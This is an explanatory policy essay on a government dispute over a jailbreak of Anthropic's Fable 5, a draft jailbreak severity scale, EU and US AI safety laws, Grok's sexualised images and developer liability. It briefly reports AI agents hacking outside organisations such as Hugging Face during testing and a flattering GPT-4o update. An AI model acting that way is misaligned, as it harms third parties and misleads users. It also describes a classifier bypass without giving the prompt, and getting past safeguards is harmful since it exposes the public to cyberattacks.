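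The dispute was partly about Anthropic's attitude. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official complained that the company had not taken the request to fix the problem seriously enough. A source close to Anthropic said its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. Semafor also reported that officials suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had not raised this when they discussed the jailbreak.

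### How serious was the bypass?

Anthropic later ran the tasks in Amazon's report on other models. Several less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the technique had given access only to routine defensive work inside its safety margin.

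These results are good evidence that the specific answers in the report gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about the technique. The test used only easy flaws, so it can't rule out that the technique might also work on code with flaws that only Fable 5 could find. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities that make Mythos unusual, but Anthropic was both the developer and the tester. The code that demonstrated an exploit also appears to conflict with Anthropic's published policy, which says that Fable 5's classifiers should block exploit development.

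Security professionals outside the company mostly took its side. About 100 of them signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, arguing that other models could do similar work and that defenders needed the best tools. Moussouris told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report. She also thought nobody could meaningfully fix the bypass, because defenders need a model that repairs code and explains why the repair matters.

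Anthropic changed its safeguards by training a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. It has not said how much this increased false positives. The 99% figure applies only to this known technique. If 1% of independent attempts got through, someone who tried 100 times would still have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says the answers that get through may lack the detail an attacker would need.

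Blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8, which in Anthropic's comparison found the same vulnerabilities, so an attacker may get much the same answer unless that model's own safeguards prevent it. The new classifier probably did more to end the dispute than to reduce the risk from the flaws Amazon reported.

On 26 June the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's own experts thought highly of the safeguards it had treated as inadequate on 12 June. Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic also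 promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, and staff and computing power for joint research.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic blamed part of the trouble on the lack of an agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is. In July it published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the scale to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to decide which software flaws to fix first.

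The scale scores a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | What gives a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack it works on | Many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to turn the known technique into a working attack | The model does most of the work |
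| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | It is already public |

The total score places a jailbreak at one of five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however easy or well known it is.

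Assessors may raise the calculated level but not lower it. They may raise it, for example, if the jailbreak has revealed a previously unknown flaw in widely used software, or if the developer has no quick way to block the jailbreak. This rule stops a developer from calculating an embarrassing score and then arguing it down, but the developer can still score the four axes leniently.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a logging tool built into much of the world's software, which became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had made a model find Log4Shell that month, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large and the jailbreak serious. If a jailbroken model finds the same flaw today, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell and the capability gain is therefore zero.

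That is sensible for Log4Shell, since the tools that caught up also help defenders. It would be less reassuring for a flaw that nobody had published or repaired. If five widely available models became able to find such a flaw, a jailbreak that got a sixth model to find it would score zero, even though far more people could now carry out the attack. The scale measures what one jailbreak adds, which is the right basis for deciding how urgently its developer should respond, but the total danger could grow while the scores fall.

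Adding up the axes can also understate the seriousness of a jailbreak. If each axis ran from 0 to 4, for example, a jailbreak that gives experts a dramatic new ability but is narrow, awkward and secret might score 4, 1, 1 and 0, a total of 6. One that gives a novice slight help but is broad, easy and public might score 1, 3, 4 and 4, a total of 12. Assessors could raise the first jailbreak's rating, but only if they noticed the problem. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) warns that combining such factors into one number can hide what each contributes. Publishing the four scores beside the level would largely solve this.

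The scale might not have settled the argument over Fable 5 either. By Anthropic's comparison, the bypass gave a capability gain of about zero and was CJS-0. Sacks would presumably have scored it high, because he described it as opening the way to a cyberweapon. If Moussouris was right that nobody could meaningfully fix it, that is one of the scale's listed reasons for raising a level. The two sides would still have had to agree on who ran the comparison and how hard the test code should be.

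### Other scales, and no standard yet

In late November 2026, Anthropic still described CJS as an early draft. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) welcome CJS's focus on real harm and its comparison with existing tools, but say it remains open whether CJS will become a shared standard that no single company controls.

Other groups have also produced scales. The Frontier Model Forum's proposed rating overlaps with much of CJS. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), published in October, grades answers by whether they legitimise harm and whether they enable it, but its first version covers only single-exchange attacks on eight open-weight systems. *CyberDualEval* (2026), published in November, has a four-level score for how much work is still needed to turn a model's answer into a usable attack. Such a score would have been useful in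 June, when much of the argument was about how far repaired code is from an exploit.

CNAS had proposed a scale while Fable 5 was still offline that rates jailbreaks by how many kinds of request they unlock, whether they work in long agentic tasks, how dangerous the unlocked content is and how many people can reproduce them. The bigger difference from CJS is who would do the scoring. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to run a permanent process for receiving reports of jailbreaks, reproducing them, trying them on models from across the industry and rating their severity. The government would then choose a response to match the severity, from asking for a patch to cutting off public access.

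### Acting without an agreed standard

Riegler and colleagues see the episode as a dispute about measurement, with no shared way to measure how much the bypass added to what other models could do. They argue that restricting access was the only tool available and that governments and companies improvised under time pressure.

Export controls also fitted the problem poorly. They distinguish between Americans and foreigners, but the bypass worked for anyone who typed the right request. Under the order, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5, but a Canadian hospital's security team could not. Because Anthropic was unable to tell Americans from foreigners, everyone lost access for more than two weeks, including defenders who were using the model to repair software.

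The government had a case for acting quickly. A company with no obvious motive to exaggerate had reported a way around the safeguards on a model that its own developer considered dangerous. If the report had been as serious as officials feared, waiting for the industry to agree on a scale would have been reckless. A pause of a few days to reproduce the finding seems defensible, and Anthropic would have been in a stronger position if it had offered one. But if Anthropic's source is right, a 90-minute deadline with no details gave Anthropic no real chance to check anything.

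The most useful check, a comparison with other public models, was also fairly quick. By the evening of 12 June, Anthropic could already say that other public models could find the same flaws. CAISI could have repeated the comparison on harder code within days, and its result would have carried more weight than the company's. The choice of expert also mattered. Kahn cites an unnamed source, quoted by Axios, who said that Anthropic's decision to consult Moussouris may have inflamed tensions because the administration regarded her as a political opponent. Both sides would have found it harder to dismiss an evaluator they had agreed on beforehand.

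The government may use this power on other developers too. An official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration, although the June 2026 executive order describes early government access as voluntary. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't cooperate. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, objected to making policy through private letters to individual companies. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided the process is fair, transparent, set out in statute and based on technical facts.

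## What do AI safety laws require, and who enforces them?

Anthropic wants governments to be able to block a model's release only if a statute gives them that power. The EU already has such a statute, the AI Act, which lets the European Commission order a developer to withdraw a model. California and New York have passed laws that mainly require developers to publish safety plans and follow them. The US federal government has asked developers to cooperate voluntarily and has tried to override the states' laws.

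### The EU's AI Act

The EU AI Act covers every company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, these developers must document how they trained and tested a model and give regulators the documents on request. They must also tell businesses that build on the model what it can and can't do, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of free, open-source models don't have to provide the documentation or inform those businesses unless the model poses a "systemic risk".

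The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. *Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) sets out four more duties for developers of such models. They must test the model, including by attacking it; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents without undue delay; and secure the model against intruders. The article requires an "adequate" level of protection only for the security duty. It doesn't specify, for example, how far a developer must reduce the risk that someone uses the model to write ransomware.

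A Code of Practice published in July 2025 fills in much of the detail. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta refused to sign, and xAI, the company behind Grok, signed only the safety and security chapter. Under that chapter, a developer writes a safety framework, decides in advance what level of risk it will accept, and sends the Commission a report on each new model's risks and safeguards. Outside evaluators must normally test the model too. The deadline for reporting an incident ranges from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health.

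The Code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. Only compliance with a formal European standard creates a legal presumption that a developer has met its duties, so signing the Code isn't a complete defence.

The European Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, get access to a model to evaluate it, require better safeguards, and restrict or recall the model. The Commission's *Article 101* page puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, and give the developer a chance to respond. The Commission prefers to start with "technical compliance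 dialogues" and to use its formal powers if those are not enough.

So far the AI Office has mostly requested information. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers, dates the first formal requests to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic received requests after their agents hacked outside organisations, including Hugging Face in OpenAI's case. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked both companies for more information in November, including how many incidents there had been and what they had changed in response.

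It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. Some lawyers say its research exemption exempts testing, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that developers use for research or prototyping before putting them on the market. But Article 55 requires developers to address systemic risks that "may stem from the development" of a model, which would make little sense if the Act covered nothing that happens before release. This argument for coverage seems stronger for a model already on the market than for one that is never released.

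Uuk also describes an open letter in which campaign groups and researchers urge EU leaders to enforce the rules fully. The signatories point out that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and they want the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). It applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risk, which safeguards they use and how they involve outside evaluators. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of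 its risk assessments.

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as roughly a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon. The definition would not cover a chatbot's contribution to one user's suicide.

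California's SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*). A large developer breaks the law if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a false statement or doesn't follow its own framework. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, less than a thousandth of the EU fine in the example above.

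SB 53 also protects certain employees who report serious dangers to the Attorney General, a federal authority or colleagues with the power to act. It doesn't cover reports to private evaluators such as METR, so it offers little help to an employee in a dispute over contact with them, like Korbak's with OpenAI.

An early dispute concerned the duty to follow a framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for a model with high cyber abilities. OpenAI disputed this, saying the framework required those safeguards only if a model could also act autonomously over long periods, but it admitted that the wording was ambiguous. Under SB 53, whether OpenAI broke the law depends on what it had promised, regardless of how good the model's safeguards were.

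Little official information exists on how well developers have complied. According to ZwillGen, the state must produce annual reports on incidents starting in January 2027, but these will be anonymised and aggregated.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody had enforced it by December 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It closely follows SB 53 and uses the same $500 million threshold. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a developer's first violation and $3 million for any later one.

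New York's RAISE Act is stricter in some respects. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules. The Attorney General can sue a developer for failing to report or for making false statements, but private citizens can't sue under the Act, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*.

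The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden large developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and the final version left out the ban. In California, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent such harm, and later signed SB 53. Both states considered requiring adequate safeguards but chose to require developers to publish a plan and follow it.

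### How a developer can obey the law with weak safeguards

If a law requires developers to have adequate safeguards, a regulator has to prove that the safeguards were too weak for the danger, but if it requires a developer to follow a published plan, the regulator has to prove that the developer didn't follow it.

Suppose a large developer's framework says the developer will test each model before release with 200 fixed requests for help attacking power grids. An outside firm will check the results, and the developer will release the model if it refuses at least 95% of the requests. The model refuses 196, or 98%. The developer publishes this result, reports incidents on time and reviews its framework every year. A week after release, an expert gets past the safeguards in 10 minutes with a publicly known attack. The developer has followed its framework, because it never promised that the model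 would withstand attacks of that kind.

A competitor promises 1,000 hours of expert red-teaming but stops at 900 to meet a launch date. It has broken the law and the first developer hasn't, even though the competitor's safeguards are far stronger. Because of this, a company's lawyers may advise it to promise less.

Plan-based laws still have advantages. A state can enforce them without first settling how strong a safeguard must be, which the experts in the Fable 5 dispute couldn't agree on. Publication lets outsiders compare companies. A developer in California must also publish and justify any important change to its framework, so it can't quietly lower its standards. But these advantages depend on critics who read the plans and a public that cares. If customers and investors don't mind a weak plan, the law gives the developer little reason to improve it.

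In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act to add a rule that depends on whether safeguards are adequate. The rule bans AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. According to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the ban covers systems intended for that purpose. It also covers any other system if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent it reliably. A company that faithfully followed its published plan would still fail that test if its safeguards didn't work. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026.

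### Companion chatbots

Separate state laws cover harm to individual users, which SB 53 largely leaves out. California's SB 243 applies to anyone who offers people in the state a chatbot that can meet their social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, including deployers that have never trained a model. These operators must have a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must publish its details. The protocol must include referring users at risk to a crisis service. If operators know that a user is a minor, they must also take reasonable measures against sexual content and remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human.

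New York's law on AI companions requires reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to help, along with regular reminders that the user isn't talking to a human. It differs from California's law mainly in enforcement. New York's Attorney General can seek penalties, while in California a person injured by a violation can sue.

The reminders are easy to check but probably do little for someone in crisis. The protocols matter more, but neither law sets a minimum performance standard for them. A protocol might reliably produce a helpline number in the first exchange but fail after the user has pushed back for an hour, as SAFE-Teen's results suggest some would. A court would have to decide whether such a protocol meets the law.

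The main terms of these laws are as follows.

| Law | In force from | Who is covered | Main duties | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
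| EU AI Act, ban on sexual deepfakes and child abuse material | December 2026 | Companies that offer AI systems, and deployers that use them to make such material | Don't offer a system that readily makes it and lacks adequate safeguards | National authorities and, for some systems, the Commission | 7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Frontier developers, with most duties on those above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models and incidents | Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
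| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Much the same developers as SB 53 | Much the same as SB 53, but with 72 hours to report incidents | Department of Financial Services and Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| California SB 243 | January 2026 | Operators of companion chatbots | Maintain and publish a suicide-prevention protocol, protect known minors | Injured people, by suing | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
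| New York companion law | November 2025 | Operators of AI companions | Detect suicidal thoughts, refer users to help, give regular reminders | Attorney General | $15,000 a day |

### The federal government and the states

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to design a voluntary framework for working with frontier developers before they release a model. Agencies had until 1 August, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). Developers that take part give the government access to certain models up to 30 days before a wider release. Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained* quotes a clause stating that the order creates no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", so a developer can decline to take part without breaking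 the order. Ten days after the order, however, the government used export controls to force Fable 5 offline, so it could evidently block a model without a licensing law.

Trump had planned to sign a version of the order on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after Sacks raised concerns. BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) calls the final order a scaled-back version of that draft. But Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026) notes that the final order is nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on 22 May, so it is unclear how much the concerns changed the order.

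The administration has been more forceful towards the states. Federal law can override state law (pre-emption), and technology companies have long wanted Congress to do this for AI. The Senate rejected one attempt in July 2025, voting 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). Hochul still approved the RAISE Act eight days later.

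A president can't repeal a state law by executive order. The administration has to persuade a court that the law is invalid or get Congress to override it. In Colorado, the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against a state law on algorithmic discrimination, according to Pillsbury (2026). Pillsbury also describes a bipartisan discussion draft from June 2026 that would create a federal framework and temporarily pre-empt certain state AI laws. The draft has no legal force, and developers must keep complying with SB 53 unless a court or Congress displaces it. The companion chatbot laws look less likely to be pre-empted, because the December order told officials not to propose pre-empting state laws on child safety.

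### Amodei's proposal for binding rules

In November 2026 Amodei proposed a much stricter federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Frontier developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators working inside the company. The government could block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause in AI development.

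The EU can already order a developer to withdraw a model, but the blocking power Amodei proposes would apply earlier, during training. That could prevent incidents like the Hugging Face attack, in which testing caused the damage. It would also require a government agency to judge how dangerous a model is before it is finished, which is harder than testing a finished one.

Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means regulation that ends up serving the companies it should control, often by keeping out their competitors. His criticism has some merit. Anthropic can afford resident evaluators much more easily than a new rival, and an agency short of experts would probably lean on the leading companies when it wrote its tests. But the same law would let the government stop Anthropic's training runs, and a revenue threshold like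 California's would exempt most start-ups. Sacks's criticism seems a good reason to keep developers from writing the tests, but a weaker reason not to require tests.

### What happened when Grok's safeguards failed

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X could get xAI's chatbot, Grok, to undress people in ordinary photos with a short request and no jailbreak. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that users created at least 23,000 sexualised images of children this way and spread them on X. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that figure from a sample, so the true number could be higher or lower.

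Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, according to reports of internal documents. Vergnolle argues that the company deliberately removed safeguards or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. The motive is hard to prove from outside, but any testing of the image tool would have quickly revealed this problem.

X first limited image generation to paying subscribers. In mid-January it said it would stop Grok from editing photos of real people to put them in revealing clothing. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported in June that explicit images were still on the platform. Failing to remove old images is a different failure from generating new ones, though both harm the same people.

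In Britain, the media regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X in January under the Online Safety Act. The maximum fine is 10% of worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater (Indonesia Tribune, *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes*, 2026). The Act mainly regulates services where users share material with each other, and Ofcom said in February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the separate Grok app. In July, Jess Asato, a Labour MP, asked the High Court to order xAI to build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*, 2026).

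Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) notes that the European Commission also opened an investigation into X in January under the Digital Services Act. This law requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services create and take effective measures against them, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. X had published three annual risk reports, but Vergnolle found that none assessed Grok and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

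The case may depend on whether X had to include Grok in its reports. Vergnolle, who examined the legal and technical links between X and Grok, argues that each of Grok's three variants is either part of X's service or a related system that X should have assessed. The investigation was still open on 3 December 2026. Such cases are slow, and the Commission took more than two and a half years to reach preliminary findings against Meta over scam advertisements. It announced them that same day, in proceedings it had opened in April 2024, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026).

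The EU's new ban would have fitted the facts better, but it came 11 months too late. In early January, Grok made these images on request, without any technical modification, and had no reliable safeguards against them. When the images show adults, though, the ban covers only intimate parts or sexually explicit activity, so it might still allow a photo edited to show a woman in a bikini.

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation on 14 January and sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter two days later. He relied on state laws against non-consensual sexual images, child sexual abuse material and unfair business practices. SB 53 had been in force for two weeks but did not cover these images, because they are not a catastrophic risk under its definition. X announced its new restrictions at about the same time, but regulators in several countries were already demanding changes,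 so it is hard to say how much California's action contributed. Barmann (2026) reported in *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images* that the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued in November.

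## What must an injured person prove to hold a developer liable?

The people in the images would receive none of the fines that regulators could impose on xAI. To get compensation, they would have to sue, as would most other people hurt by a failed safeguard. In the United States, they would usually claim negligence, product liability or both. Ramakrishnan concludes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers so far.

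Suppose a criminal with little programming skill jailbreaks a model and gets it to write ransomware, which shuts down a hospital. The hospital postpones an emergency operation, and the delay leaves the patient permanently disabled. The police never find the criminal, so the patient sues the developer. To win a negligence claim, the patient must show that the developer owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury for which the law awards damages. The patient must prove that each point is more likely true than not (Choi 2024, *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*).

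### Duty and damage

Duty is usually easy to show when someone suffers a physical injury. Choi describes a broad modern duty not to create unreasonable risks to others, so it doesn't matter that the patient never used the model. But judges sometimes rule that a whole category of claims falls outside negligence law. Car dealers, for example, have no duty to check that their customers hold valid driving licences. A developer could seek a similar ruling by arguing that selling general-purpose software is ordinary commerce.

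The hospital would have a harder case if it sued over its own lost revenue, because courts are usually reluctant to allow claims for purely economic loss. Some courts allow them if the loss has clear limits, and Choi notes that data breaches have become an exception.

Ramakrishnan points out that these limits leave some victims of careless developers with nobody to sue. An AI sales agent might defraud a customer, or a chatbot might hold sexualised conversations with a child and cause severe distress. Under existing doctrine the developer probably owes no duty in either case, and nobody can sue the model. Ramakrishnan proposes a duty to take care not to release agents whose actions would be crimes or intentional torts if a person performed them. This extension seems sensible because it would cover fraud without making developers liable for every lost sale.

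### Breach and the Hand formula

A developer breaches its duty if it fails to take reasonable care. One way to decide what is reasonable comes from a 1947 opinion by an American judge, Learned Hand, about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor with nobody aboard. Under the Hand formula, leaving out a precaution is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm and *L* is the size of the loss. If a precaution only reduces the risk, *P* is the size of the reduction.

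Suppose a safety classifier costs $5 million a year and would cut the yearly chance of a $2 billion harm from 1% to 0.5%. The expected harm would fall from $20 million a year to $10 million. Leaving the classifier out is negligent because this $10 million reduction is greater than its cost.

Once the developer has that classifier, it might consider another $5 million measure that would cut the chance of harm from 0.5% to 0.3%. This would save only $4 million a year, so under the formula the developer is not negligent if it skips the measure, even if the harm then happens and the measure might have prevented it.

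The burden also includes costs to other people. If the original classifier wrongly blocks six million harmless requests a year, and each block costs a user a dollar in lost time, the total burden is $11 million and the developer may leave the classifier out. Ramakrishnan considers counting these costs one of negligence law's main advantages, since general-purpose models bring many benefits that their developers aren't paid for.

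The formula is only as reliable as its inputs. The fall from 1% to 0.5% would have to come from a risk estimate like the one by Clymer and colleagues, in which changing one guess about attackers' persistence could more than triple the result. Each side would hire an expert with a different guess. Jurors usually skip the calculation and decide what a reasonably prudent developer would have done.

Being negligent can also be cheaper for a developer. If the developer could pay at most $500 million in damages, the classifier would save it only $2.5 million a year in expected payments, half of what the classifier costs.

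### Evidence of reasonable care

The same document can help either side.

| Evidence | How it can help the injured person | How it can help the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Test records | The developer knew of a weakness and released the model anyway | The developer looked for weaknesses and repaired what it found |
| Industry custom | Competitors used a safeguard that this developer left out | The developer did what its competitors did, though a whole industry can be careless |
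| Statutes and safety standards | The developer broke a rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | Compliance is persuasive, but doesn't settle the matter |
| The developer's own framework | The developer broke its own promise | The developer kept a demanding promise |

What the law treats as reasonable care changes as safeguards become more common. Choi writes that a reasonable developer needn't adopt research that isn't yet well established in practice, but can't plead ignorance of a common technique. Classifiers that run on a model's internal activations were until recently a research topic, but Anthropic, Google and OpenAI now use them in products. Developers will find it harder each year to justify leaving them out.

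Formal standards have been less useful. Choi criticises the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology for listing broad principles and leaving the thresholds to human judgement. Choi instead suggests holding AI developers to the same standard as doctors, who meet their duty if they follow an established practice in their field, even when other doctors disagree with it. That would suit a field with no consensus, but because only a handful of companies build the most capable models, they would largely be setting their own legal standard.

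American courts generally accept a company's internal rules as evidence but don't treat them as the legal standard, partly because doing so would encourage companies to write weaker rules. A negligence case can therefore come out the opposite way from a case under California's SB 53. The developer that promised 1,000 hours of red-teaming and stopped at 900 broke that law, but it could persuade a jury that 900 hours was ample. A jury could also find the developer that promised only 200 fixed test requests negligent, even though it complied with SB 53, because an expert got past its safeguards in 10 minutes.

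Public statements can also show what a developer knew. OpenAI has admitted that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, so it would have difficulty arguing that a later failure of that kind was unforeseeable.

Most of this evidence is in the developer's files, and getting it through a lawsuit is slow and expensive. Ramakrishnan therefore proposes a "behavioral malfunction doctrine". If a model behaved in a clearly flawed way, such as encouraging a child to commit suicide, a jury could find the developer negligent without further proof of carelessness. Courts already allow a similar inference in accidents that rarely happen without negligence. I think most judges would agree that the proposal would help a bereaved family more than the hospital patient. Skilled attackers have eventually beaten nearly every safeguard, so a successful jailbreak alone is weak evidence of carelessness.

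### Does liability discourage testing?

A developer that finds a weakness creates a record that a jury may later read. Ramakrishnan argues that the threat of liability therefore discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, and finds this especially worrying because society relies on developers to discover those risks. In its account of the GPT-4o update that made the model too flattering, for example, OpenAI admits that some expert testers had doubts before the release. Other developers benefited from that admission, but a lawyer suing OpenAI could also use it.

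Avoiding tests is risky too, because a court can hold a developer responsible for what it should have known. A company that released a powerful model without trying to jailbreak it would look careless to almost any jury. Liability therefore probably does little to discourage tests that everyone expects. It is more likely to discourage research into dangers no outsider has thought of, because nobody would blame the developer for skipping it.

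### Would a better safeguard have prevented the injury?

The patient must also prove that the injury would not have happened without the developer's carelessness. In the Hand example, the missing classifier would have halved the risk. If nothing more is known about the attack, there is a 50% chance that the classifier would have stopped it. That is not "more likely than not", so the developer could win despite being negligent. If the classifier would have cut the risk by 60% instead, the patient could win full damages.

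Evidence about the particular attack can settle whether the missing classifier would have stopped it. An expert could run the criminal's conversation through the classifier and see whether it blocks the request. This requires a surviving record of the conversation, and Anthropic normally keeps Fable 5 traffic for 30 days. Even if the classifier blocks the recorded request, the developer can argue that the criminal would have reworded it and tried again.

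The developer can also argue that the criminal could have got the same ransomware elsewhere. Open-weight models are only months behind the leading closed models on cyber tasks, so this will sometimes be true. Studies of uplift could then help decide the case.

### Is a chatbot a product?

Under product liability, the patient would have to prove that the model was defective but not that the developer was careless. Product liability applies only if the model is a product. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) quotes the definition in the Restatement, an influential summary of American law, which covers "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption", and a chatbot isn't tangible. Choi adds that teams of people continuously manage AI systems behind the scenes, which makes the systems look more like a service.

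On the other hand, a developer sells much the same chatbot to millions of people, controls its design and knows far more about its dangers than users do. Those are good reasons to treat the chatbot as a product, like a car or a drug. According to Ramakrishnan, no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service, though a federal court in Florida let a case against a chatbot company go ahead in 2025.

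Legislators may settle the question before courts do. *AI Liability and Product Safety* (Anguiano, 2026) describes a Georgia bill that would allow courts to treat generative AI as personal property in product cases involving minors. Bills in Illinois and Maryland would make developers liable for defective designs and inadequate warnings.

Product liability would still not cover some harm, because it generally applies only to products that a company has sold or distributed. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face during internal testing, there was no sale, so a claim would have to be based on negligence or another part of the law.

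### When is a model's design defective?

American courts use two main tests for a design defect, and states differ in which they apply. Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. A parent can reasonably expect a general-purpose chatbot not to encourage a child to self-harm, so the test fits that case well.

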